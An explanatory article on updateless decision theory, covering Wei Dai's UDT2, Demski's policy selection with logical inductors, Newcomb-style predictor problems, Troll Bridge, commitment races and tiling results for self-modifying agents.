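The simulations in step 5 end because K only has to follow each original agent until it changes or runs out of time, so K never has to simulate itself. The time limit must leave A enough ticks to run K. A limit of 10^98 ticks would work even if it took 40 ticks to simulate one tick of either agent, since the two simulations would take at most 8 × 10^99 ticks. B has to decide within the same limit, so it must leave almost all its extra time unused.

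Dai called it "plausible" that A would become K, but did not prove it. The value 1 + r is correct only if B defects when it does not become K. If B might cooperate with a defector but not with K, A could do better by defecting.

### The two numbered copies

UDT2 can also solve the coordination problem that led to UDT1.1. In that problem, two copies of an agent receive different numbers and earn money only if their outputs differ. Dai expected both copies to become the program T, "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B".

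For this to work, M must treat "S, upon input 1, becomes T" and "S, upon input 2, becomes T" as positively correlated. Suppose that if one copy becomes T, the other does so with probability r and otherwise returns A or B at random. The total payoff is $20 if the outputs differ, so becoming T is worth

20r + 10(1 − r) = 10 + 10r.

With the same correlation, a program that always returns A is worth 10 − 10r. Any positive r therefore favours T.

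The reverse program, "return B if the input is 1, otherwise return A", is worth just as much. If copy 1 becomes T and copy 2 becomes the reverse program, both return A and earn nothing. The copies must break the tie the same way, even though each calculates with a different input. UDT1.1 guarantees this by ignoring the input until it has chosen a policy. UDT2 has no such rule, so a small effect of the input on M's estimates could stop the copies from coordinating. Dai thought the lack of this rule might make UDT2 a better starting point for bargaining problems.

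### Dai's claims about the other problems

Dai also thought that UDT2 solved Drescher's problem and his own two variants of Newcomb's problem, but he left out the details, so the derivations below are reconstructions.

In the time-limited predictor problem, suppose M understands the rules by an interrupt well before tick 10^100. If S becomes "return one box" at that point, Omega's simulation of S does the same and Omega fills the box, so the program is worth $1,000,000. Becoming "return two boxes" or waiting until after the deadline is worth $1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes before the deadline.

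Waiting for one more interrupt and then one-boxing is also worth $1,000,000, so an agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting has to recognise the last interrupt before the deadline. A tiny penalty for each tick would remove the tie, and the derivation would then need only the assumption that M understands the problem early enough.

In the million boxes problem, UDT2 can choose a program that performs a long calculation and reads the box number from the result. If h is the probability that Omega cannot foresee the result, the program is worth about $999,999 · h, while naming a box that Omega can foresee is worth nothing. The program is therefore the better choice even if h is small. Foreseeing which program the agent will become doesn't help Omega if Omega cannot finish running that program.

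The agent must start the calculation within its first 10^50 ticks, and the calculation must have almost no shortcuts. M does not have to prove that the calculation is this hard, but the agent has a good chance of winning only if M picks one for which h is substantial. Dai's claim therefore depends on an assumption about computational difficulty that is missing from his statement of the problem.

In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, M might know at an early interrupt that the predictor is 99% reliable, but not yet have calculated its prediction. Becoming "return one box" is then worth far more than becoming "return two boxes". If the agent waits until it has calculated the prediction, it will two-box and lose the million, so it should become a one-boxer immediately.

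The predictor must be able to follow the agent up to that interrupt. In the formal model from *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the predictor searches for proofs of up to N symbols. With N = 10^100, it could find a proof that traces the agent's whole run if the agent changed before about tick 10^50. A shorter proof might allow the agent to change later.

M also has to recognise that waiting is dangerous. In the time-limited problem, Omega announces the deadline, but in Drescher's problem the danger begins when M works out the prediction. To know when that will happen, M has to forecast its own calculations without carrying them out. If it assumes that it will still favour one-boxing at the next interrupt, it may keep thinking and work out the prediction before then.

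### What the agent believes at the first interrupt

In 2011, Dai considered UDT2 the most promising way to fix some of UDT1's problems. When he later reposted the proposal, he wrote that he was "not very happy with it currently", but gave no reason. One weak point is that UDT2 does not specify how long M should run before the first interrupt.

If the first interrupt comes too late, M may already know the prediction in Drescher's problem, and the agent will become a two-boxer. A late interrupt is less of a problem in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, because B can still become K after discovering that A has done so, as long as the limit has not expired.

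An early interrupt requires little knowledge in Drescher's problem. Suppose that M assigns probability r to the predictor being 99% reliable and, if it isn't, assigns the same probability to a full box whatever the agent does. The probability of a full box is then higher by 0.98r if the agent one-boxes than if it two-boxes. This difference has to exceed 0.001, so r only needs to be slightly more than one in a thousand.

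But always interrupting M as early as possible would be reckless. M needs time to process the problem, and its first estimates may be poor. When the agent compares many programs using poor estimates, the program with the highest estimate is likely to be one that M has overrated. The agent then becomes that program and may be unable to change back. It could avoid this by waiting, but it relies on the same M to estimate the value of waiting.

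Even a good choice may replace UDT2 with a much simpler program. An agent that becomes "return one box" has no decision theory for its next problem, unless the new program switches back to UDT2 afterwards. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies whether an agent's design persists when the agent can modify itself. Its formalism leaves out time and causality, and any assumption that a modification affects only the future is part of a particular decision problem. UDT2 needs an explicit account of time, because whether a predictor foresees a change can depend on the tick at which the agent makes it.

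### Why both players should choose the same K

Dai did not specify program K's time limit. Let K1 be the version with a limit of 10^90 ticks and K2 the version with 10^91. Each cooperates only if both players become that exact version. If A becomes K1 and B becomes K2, both defect and get 1, although both were willing to cooperate. Even a comment in the source code could make two versions different.

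A more tolerant program could cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other player's program will cooperate with it. The two programs would not have to be identical, but each would need enough time to find its proof.

The difference in computing time also helps, because B can simulate A and then adopt A's version. But if A can count on B to adapt, A may have a better option than K. Suppose that A has a source of randomness and becomes a program that cooperates with probability 0.6 if B becomes an unconditional cooperator, and otherwise defects. B gets

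0.6 · 2 = 1.2

by accepting, and only 1 by defecting. A gets

0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 3 = 2.4,

which is more than the 2 it would get if both became K. This gives A the advantage that the human has in Slepnev's number game.

B could protect itself by becoming a program that rejects unequal offers before it learns what A has done. If A doesn't find out about this in time, its offer fails and both get 1. UDT2 lets each player choose when to bind itself, so it also gives both a reason to enter the commitment races Kokotajlo described. K shares the gains from cooperation fairly, but UDT2 doesn't make it the only program the players could settle on.

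### Whether others can predict the choice of program

A UDT2 agent runs M, compares programs and breaks ties before it becomes one of those programs. A predictor that cannot follow this process may be unable to foresee the result, even if the result is simple. For example, if Omega stops its simulation at tick 10^80 and M's first interrupt comes at tick 10^85, Omega leaves the box empty even though the agent later becomes "return one box". The agent cannot consider the effects of its running time until it reaches an interrupt.

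The program it chooses may also be hard to understand. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* raises this concern about a later method, policy selection. Demski would ideally want good policies to have a legible structure, instead of the agent blindly choosing programs.

Sometimes the agent needs its choice of program to be unpredictable. Suppose Omega changes the million-box game to offer a million programs that the agent could become. Omega pays $1,000,000 unless it correctly predicted which one the agent would choose. A long calculation inside the chosen program no longer helps, because the agent has already made the choice that Omega predicts. If Omega can follow M and the tie-breaking rule, every program is worth nothing, and UDT2 is in the same position as UDT1 with the boxes.

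## Choosing a policy before thinking it through

UDT2 lets an agent decide when to stop thinking, but Dai never defined it precisely. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski describes a similar method with an explicit formula. The agent thinks briefly, chooses a policy using its beliefs at that point, and then continues thinking. The policy specifies how the agent will act on whatever it works out later. A logical inductor supplies both the early beliefs and the later ones.

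### Logical inductors

A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that if someone's probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the person will accept and is certain to lose money on. *Understanding Trust* points out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. That assumption is hard to apply to mathematics, where a bookmaker with unlimited computing time could win money from anyone who had not yet worked out all the consequences of their axioms.

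Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, meet a weaker standard. Their probabilities are prices in a market where simple programs, called traders, buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true. The standard requires that no trader that runs fast enough can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose a simple program can recognise a family of theorems before they have been proved individually, and the inductor keeps pricing each new theorem at 60 cents. A trader that bought a share in each would gain 40 cents every time, so the price has to approach $1. For distant digits of pi that no trader can compute in time, the price of "this digit is even" has to settle near 50 cents, because if it stayed at 70 cents, a trader that sold shares would gain 20 cents on average.

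These guarantees apply only in the long run. At any finite step, an inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and its early probabilities can be almost anything.

### How the agent selects a policy

Let P(n) be the inductor's prices after n steps, and let f be a function that grows much more slowly than n, such as the logarithm. An agent with n steps does the following.

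1. Run the inductor for m = f(n) steps.
2. From a finite set of policies Π(n), choose the policy with the highest expected payoff according to P(m).
3. On rare occasions that P(m) cannot predict, replace that policy with one picked at random.
4. Run the inductor for n steps, and do what the policy says to do given P(n).

The choice in step 2 is

best(n) = argmax over p in Π(n) of E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ],

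where E_m is the expectation according to P(m) and U(x) is the payoff in problem x. The agent's action is then policy(n) applied to P(n).

The formula uses x instead of n because n may be too large for the early inductor to have estimated anything about it. For example, if f is the logarithm in base 10 and n has 1,001 digits, m is only 1,000, and the inductor may not yet have assigned a probability to any statement that contains n in full. The formula therefore selects the policy that does best across all problems x with the same m. The agent should lose little by this, because the policy can use the actual n when the agent acts.

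A policy here is a program that reads P(n). One program takes whichever action is best according to P(n), which amounts to using everything the agent has learned. Another takes one box whatever P(n) contains. Others use some of the later beliefs and ignore the rest.

The random choices in step 3 keep the agent from avoiding an action forever because of a mistaken belief about it. If the inductor wrongly predicts that taking $10 will lose money, the agent will still take the $10 occasionally, and the result will correct the price. Proof-based agents play chicken to avoid a similar problem.

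The set Π(n) has to grow so that good policies eventually enter it, but not too fast, because an agent that picks the highest of many rough estimates tends to pick one that is too high. This was also a danger for UDT2. The market can help, because if the chosen policies regularly earned $50 less than their estimates, a trader could profit by betting against every policy whose estimate was within $40 of the highest. However, the trader needs enough time to examine all of those policies. Demski thinks that some rate of growth allows this, but he did not work out which.

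Paul Christiano commented that policy selection looked very close to UDT2. Demski replied that he knew of no problem that policy selection would get right and UDT2 wrong. He thought policy selection differed in that it can be defined precisely and uses f to control how much the agent knows when it chooses.

### Three running times in Drescher's problem

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, whether the agent wins depends on the order of three running times. For example, if f(n) is the cube root of n and the agent has a billion steps, it selects its policy after 1,000 steps. The predictor runs an inductor for a million steps and fills the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%.

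1. After 1,000 steps, the agent's inductor has not worked out what the predictor will do. It has beliefs about problems of this kind, including earlier ones in which the agent picked its policy at random.
2. The predictor has enough time to repeat those 1,000 steps, including the random pick. In the earlier problems, it therefore filled the box when the agent had picked "one-box" and left it empty when the agent had picked "two-box".
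3. The early beliefs reflect this pattern. They value "one-box" at about $1,000,000 and "two-box" at about $1,000. They also value "take the action that P(n) rates highest" at about $1,000, because an agent with that policy would work out the prediction and take both boxes.
4. The agent selects "one-box", and the predictor follows the selection and fills the box.
5. Long before its billionth step, the agent works out that the box is full. Its policy does not use this fact, so it takes one box and receives $1,000,000.

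The 95% cutoff leaves a little room for exploitation. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability r, using a calculation too long for the predictor to complete. As long as the predictor's estimate stays at 95% or above, the box is full and the agent averages

1,000,000 + 1,000 · (1 − r)

dollars. At r = 0.96, that is $1,000,040. Demski therefore expects the agent to one-box slightly more than 95% of the time. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by its estimate of r, the average is 1,000 + 999,000 · r, and the agent should always take one box.

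If the predictor instead has only 500 steps, it can no longer follow the selection, so in the earlier problems the contents of the box did not depend on which policy the agent had picked at random. The agent's inductor can also work out the prediction within its first 1,000 steps. For both reasons, the early beliefs treat the contents as fixed and rate "two-box" $1,000 higher, so the agent selects it. Over a series of such problems, the predictor learns that this agent two-boxes, even without following the selection, and leaves the box empty.

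| Steps before selection | Predictor's steps | Agent's steps | Policy selected | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | One-box | $1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000,000,000 | Two-box | $1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | Depends on poor early beliefs | Uncertain |

Policy selection does not automatically help with the time-limited predictor. An agent that follows step 4 exactly as written runs its inductor for all n steps before it answers, so it misses the deadline even if it selected "one-box" at the start. To meet the deadline, it would also have to notice that its policy ignores P(n) and skip the rest of the calculation.

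### The mathematical bet and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the agent uses the same cube-root rule, and Omega's bet concerns a digit of pi that takes ten million steps to compute. After 1,000 steps, the inductor prices "even" at about one half. Paying therefore has an expected value of about $4,950, so the agent selects that policy. The agent later computes the digit, finds it is even, and still pays the $100.

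If the digit takes only 500 steps to compute, the inductor has already determined that it is even when the agent selects its policy, and the agent refuses to pay. With a function f that grows more slowly, the agent would pay for easier digits too, but it would also take longer to reach sensible policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays for easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

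The same policy can use the digit elsewhere. Suppose a bookmaker also offers an even-money bet of $100 that the digit is odd. By the early beliefs, always accepting is worth nothing, while accepting only if P(n) shows an odd digit is worth

½ · 100 = 50

dollars. The agent can therefore select a policy that consults the digit for the bookmaker and disregards it for Omega. Slepnev had wanted a theory that does both.

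The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for such bets at the beginning and decide immediately how to respond. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor for the agent to recognise the bets. He also doubted that all information divides neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski considers a policy called NicerBot. It cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one P(n) gives to the other player's cooperation. Let a be the probability that A cooperates and b the probability that B does. With the payoffs used earlier, A gets an average of

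1 + 2b − a.

If B exactly matches A's probability of cooperating, a, then A gets 1 + a and does best to cooperate fully. Adding a little to the probability helps two NicerBots reach full cooperation instead of staying wherever they start, but it also makes B slightly exploitable. If B adds 0.05, A does best to cooperate 95% of the time, which earns it 2.05 instead of 2. Demski thought it plausible that the players would hover near full cooperation, but he expected the situation to change dramatically if they selected their policies after different numbers of steps.

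### How early to choose

The method doesn't specify which f to use. The agent should select its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns facts that it would do better not to act on. Demski offers no principle for finding that point, which is why he calls policy selection "just a dirty trick".

Richard Ngo, another commenter, suggested adding a stage. The agent would use its beliefs after f(f(n)) steps to decide how to use its beliefs after f(n) steps, and use those to decide how to use P(n). With a billion steps and the cube-root rule, the first stage would last 10 steps. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that each extra stage protects the agent from more facts but also gives more influence to a very early selector that may make silly decisions. How fast f should grow is still an open question.

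Demski preferred to use human intuitions about which facts an agent should disregard. He thought an agent that disregards too much may give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that disregards too little may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

Sometimes an agent cannot choose its policy early enough. In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. If the agent chooses its policy before it knows that it exists, the problem resembles Drescher's and the agent plants flowers. But the agent may know from the beginning, from its axioms or senses, that it exists. In that case, even if it chooses at the earliest stage, it treats its existence as settled and sees no reason to plant flowers.

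The agent also cannot reconsider its policy. A clever policy might still imitate a better one, for example by looking up what P(n) predicts another, similarly fast policy would do and then doing the same. Demski expects that one could prove some result of this kind, which would remove one motive for the agent to rewrite itself. But he would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use, and he doubts that policy selection leads to one.

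### Troll Bridge

In a problem called Troll Bridge, choosing earlier only postpones the failure. The agent can stay and receive 5, or cross a bridge and receive 10. A troll destroys the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses because of a random choice in step 3. The agent should therefore cross whenever it is not choosing at random.

The argument that the agent will refuse to cross uses Löb's theorem. According to this theorem, if a formal system proves "if C has a proof, then C is true", it also proves C. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it receives 0".

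1. Suppose that the inductor has received a proof of C by step f(n).
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. Either it is choosing at random, or the policy it selected as best told it to cross.
3. If n is large enough, the beliefs at step f(n) respect the proof. They value crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so the selected policy is to stay. The agent must therefore be choosing at random.
4. The troll then destroys the bridge and the agent receives 0, so C is true.
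5. The agent can follow steps 1 to 4 itself, and so can prove that if C has a proof, C is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove C. From then on, it crosses only when it chooses at random.

An agent with good early beliefs crosses and receives 10 until it finds this proof, then stays and receives 5. Experience does not correct the mistake, because the agent now crosses only at random, and the bridge is destroyed each time. A slower f delays the proof, but the agent eventually finds it with any f that keeps growing.

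Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested considering what happens when a trader that starts with 90% of the market's money tries to cross. Demski thought that this trader would quickly lose its money if the inductor's prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears. He conceded that the proof might fail at that point if the inductor's prices only approach $1.

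### Which equilibrium the agent is in

In 2019, Demski raised another objection to selecting policies early, based on games with several stable outcomes, or equilibria. In Slepnev's number game, for example, any division of the full $10 is stable. Players usually settle on one division by watching each other over many rounds, or by imagining those rounds, but a policy selector chooses before it has learned much about the other player.

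Choosing a policy early helps against an opponent that simply adapts, but two agents that both select policies end up in a commitment race of the kind Kokotajlo described.

Choosing a policy early also gives the agent a harder task and less time to do it. In the number game, an agent that chooses a number has 11 options, while an agent that chooses a reply to each number the other might write has 11^11, or about 285 billion. It has to compare these policies using its least informed beliefs, and its choice must be simple enough for others to foresee.

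Two copies of one agent can do this because they start with the same beliefs, but unrelated agents have no reason to share early beliefs. People share many beliefs largely because they have learned from the same world, and an agent that chooses its policy early has not yet done that learning.

Learning through imagined rounds turns a single game into a repeated one, and repeated games have a very large number of equilibria, including some that are bad for everyone. Slepnev responded that no way of playing is best against every possible opponent. Demski agreed, but he wanted a theory that gives an agent some way to reason about other players, as ordinary decision theory does for an uncertain environment, and he thought UDT did not provide one.

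### Learning and commitment

The difficulties with f are part of a more general trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on a fact can respond well to that fact, but other agents may exploit the dependence.

The number game shows how the right balance depends on beliefs. Suppose the agent must decide whether to write 5 in every case or to work out the human's number and write the best reply. Let h be the probability that the human can recognise an agent committed to 5. A human who recognises the commitment writes 5, and one who does not writes 9. The commitment is worth 5h to the agent, and the best reply earns it $1, so it should commit if

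h > 0.2.

An agent commits if it puts h at 0.3 but not if it puts h at 0.1. It could improve its estimate by thinking more about the human, but it may also learn the human's number that way, and an agent that is going to commit has to do so before it uses the number.

Soto argues that no rule can settle such questions independently of what the agent believes. This holds even if the agent learns everything and then decides which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, other agents can exploit the dependence just as before, and if it doesn't, it rests on the agent's earlier beliefs, which may be wrong. In the discussion below *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he concludes that an agent can avoid the problem only if it already knows which information it wants to use. It could know that by having thought for a long time, which choosing a policy early was meant to avoid,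 or by being lucky in its starting beliefs.

One reply is that engineers should be able to design software that is never worse off for thinking. In the worst case, the program could do what it would have done without the new information. Whenever it expected to lose by learning something, it could adjust its policy for that case in advance. Yudkowsky similarly held that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to each piece of information as its earlier self would have wanted.

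Soto accepts this description of an updateless agent but objects that its earlier self has to decide how to respond to facts before understanding them. Information cannot harm the agent as judged by its starting beliefs, but the agent may still do badly in the actual world if those beliefs were poor. Agents with different starting beliefs may also adopt conflicting policies.

Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto is less confident, because some tasks grow harder as the agent grows more capable. A better Go program beats any given human more easily, but not its own copy. Capable agents may find better ways both to cooperate and to take advantage of each other.

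Another proposal is to act on the result of every calculation but remain updateless about observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It loses the mathematical bet unless it can bind itself beforehand, and the commenter who proposed this accepted that loss. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation is not sharp, and that other agents might not respect it. The agent also fails in Drescher's problem, because it calculates the prediction.

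### Letting the selector learn slowly

Soto has suggested a compromise that he calls slow-learning policy selection. A small agent with little computing time chooses policies for a large agent, as in Demski's method. But the small agent also keeps learning, much more slowly than the large one, and can eventually recommend a different policy.

Under the cube-root rule, for example, the small agent has 1,000 steps when the large one has a billion. If computing the digit in Omega's bet takes ten million steps, the small agent finishes only when the large one has had 10^21 steps. Until then the agent pays, although the large agent has known the digit for most of that time. Soto believes any problem this method cannot solve is unsolvable in principle.

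Another participant in that discussion saw no trade-off here between learning and commitment. On this view, the agent can learn the prediction in Drescher's problem without harm, as long as it chooses its policy without using the prediction and only then applies the policy to what it knows. Waiting to use the prediction keeps the agent's reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow.

### Revising the starting beliefs

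LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a family of theories, from a July 2023 post, in which an agent may change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence. In a comment on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, one of the people who proposed them gives two reasons for an agent to revise its starting beliefs. It may become aware of a possibility it hadn't considered, or it may think further about how to choose starting beliefs. The agent can make either kind of revision through calculation alone.

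Demski's defence starts from the second reason. Suppose engineers want an AI to use UDT with human starting beliefs, and have narrowed these down to two candidates. The AI will be able to find out which candidate is right. If it stayed updateless about this, it would keep giving weight to the wrong candidate, perhaps with disastrous results, so the engineers should let it learn the answer. Demski thinks people and other agents are in a similar position, since they are still working out which starting beliefs they endorse.

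An agent that keeps computing may then stop honouring a commitment, because it now rejects the beliefs behind the commitment. Demski also sketches a way for the agent to honour a commitment only in part. The agent chooses as if its selves in the two outcomes of a coin toss had bargained with each other, instead of averaging over the outcomes. In one example, Omega visits five times because of the same toss, and the agent has $500 in either outcome. For each time the agent would pay $100 in the losing outcome, it receives $10,000 in the winning one. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the sums the agent ends up with in the two outcomes.

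| Times the agent pays | Final sum in the winning outcome | Final sum in the losing outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, whereas an ordinary UDT agent pays all five times. The calculation assumes that both selves influence the decision. In Nesov's single bet, the losing self has nothing to gain from the bargain, so Demski has to assume that the payments are part of a larger agreement.

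A critic in the comments on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* thought the trade-off remained, because an agent can't know in advance which revisions are safe, and someone might punish it for revising its starting beliefs just as they might punish it for using a digit of pi. Demski answered that the agent could accept Omega's offer some of the time and so gain part of both benefits. The critic replied that the agent still has to give up one of the benefits for each offer.

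Another commenter pointed out that odd starting beliefs can mislead any Bayesian agent. For example, someone might never eat apples because they believe a god will reward them for it after death. Demski thought UDT was worse off. An agent that updates can lose confidence in such a god as evidence comes in, but a UDT agent gives the possibility the same weight as it did at the start, however long it computes.

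### When an agent would keep its own design

If an agent expects to regret what it will do after more thought, it has a reason to rewrite itself first. *Understanding Trust*, published in March 2025, gives conditions under which UDT agents have no such reason. Demski and his co-authors call this property tiling, because the agent's design repeats from one moment to the next like tiles on a floor.

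Under the assumption that the payoff depends only on the agent's effective behaviour, a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Any policy that includes self-rewriting has the same expected payoff as some other policy that produces the same behaviour without it. The time-limited predictor violates this assumption if behaviour means only the action the agent takes, because the predictor pays different amounts for the same action at different ticks.

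The result for UDT1 applies more closely to an agent that keeps thinking, because a UDT1 agent does not work out all its later choices in advance. It knows only that it will make them by the same rule. The proof needs further assumptions, including one that is like a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before finding it.

None of these theorems covers an agent that is uncertain about mathematics and goes on computing. The authors conjecture that one could extend them to such an agent, but they see two obstacles. The first is that an inductor's early beliefs are too arbitrary to use as the starting beliefs of UDT. The second is that the agent's later knowledge consists of all the prices its inductor has reached, rather than a list of observations. A statement listing those prices would be far longer than any statement the earlier inductor had priced, so the agent could not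 yet assign it a probability. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the second obstacle.

For the first, the authors say what a good theory should achieve. Let O be a set of possible later findings, and suppose the agent is considering choice a. Its expected payoff is

E(U | a) = Σ P(o | a) · E(U | a, o),

where the sum runs over every finding o in O. If the choice in the branch where the agent finds o has almost no effect on the other branches or on their probabilities, UDT acts as though it had updated on o. It disregards the finding only when it sees a benefit elsewhere. An agent that reasoned this way about its own calculations would use most of what it worked out, and poor early beliefs would do less damage. Nobody has yet shown how to make a logical inductor reason like this.

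A commenter on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* doubted that even the ideal version would keep its own design. The facts that an agent's choice is linked to may change after the agent has thought for much longer. For example, a person who programs an AI decides much as other people would, while the AI, a thousand years later, may decide much as other advanced AIs would. The person may not want the AI to act on its links to those AIs. Demski accepted that a tiling theorem has to rule this out by assumption, which the commenter considered a large assumption.

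*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* questions the goal itself, treating UDT as an extreme case in which consistency, taken as the standard of rationality, conflicts with learning. An agent that keeps computing has to choose between consistency and learning whenever its later conclusions contradict the beliefs it based its policy on.

Demski has since defended a limited form of UDT by asking how one should test a decision procedure. He proposes putting the procedure into a problem and measuring how much it earns on average, so long as the beliefs the problem gives it match what happens. By this standard, UDT makes the best choices in any one such problem. But it needs starting beliefs to do so, and the problem supplies only the agent's current ones. The designer has to supply the starting beliefs, which includes deciding which mathematical truths the agent should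 treat as known from the start. Demski mentions that the agent could carry its starting beliefs along with its current ones, so that both can change as it learns.
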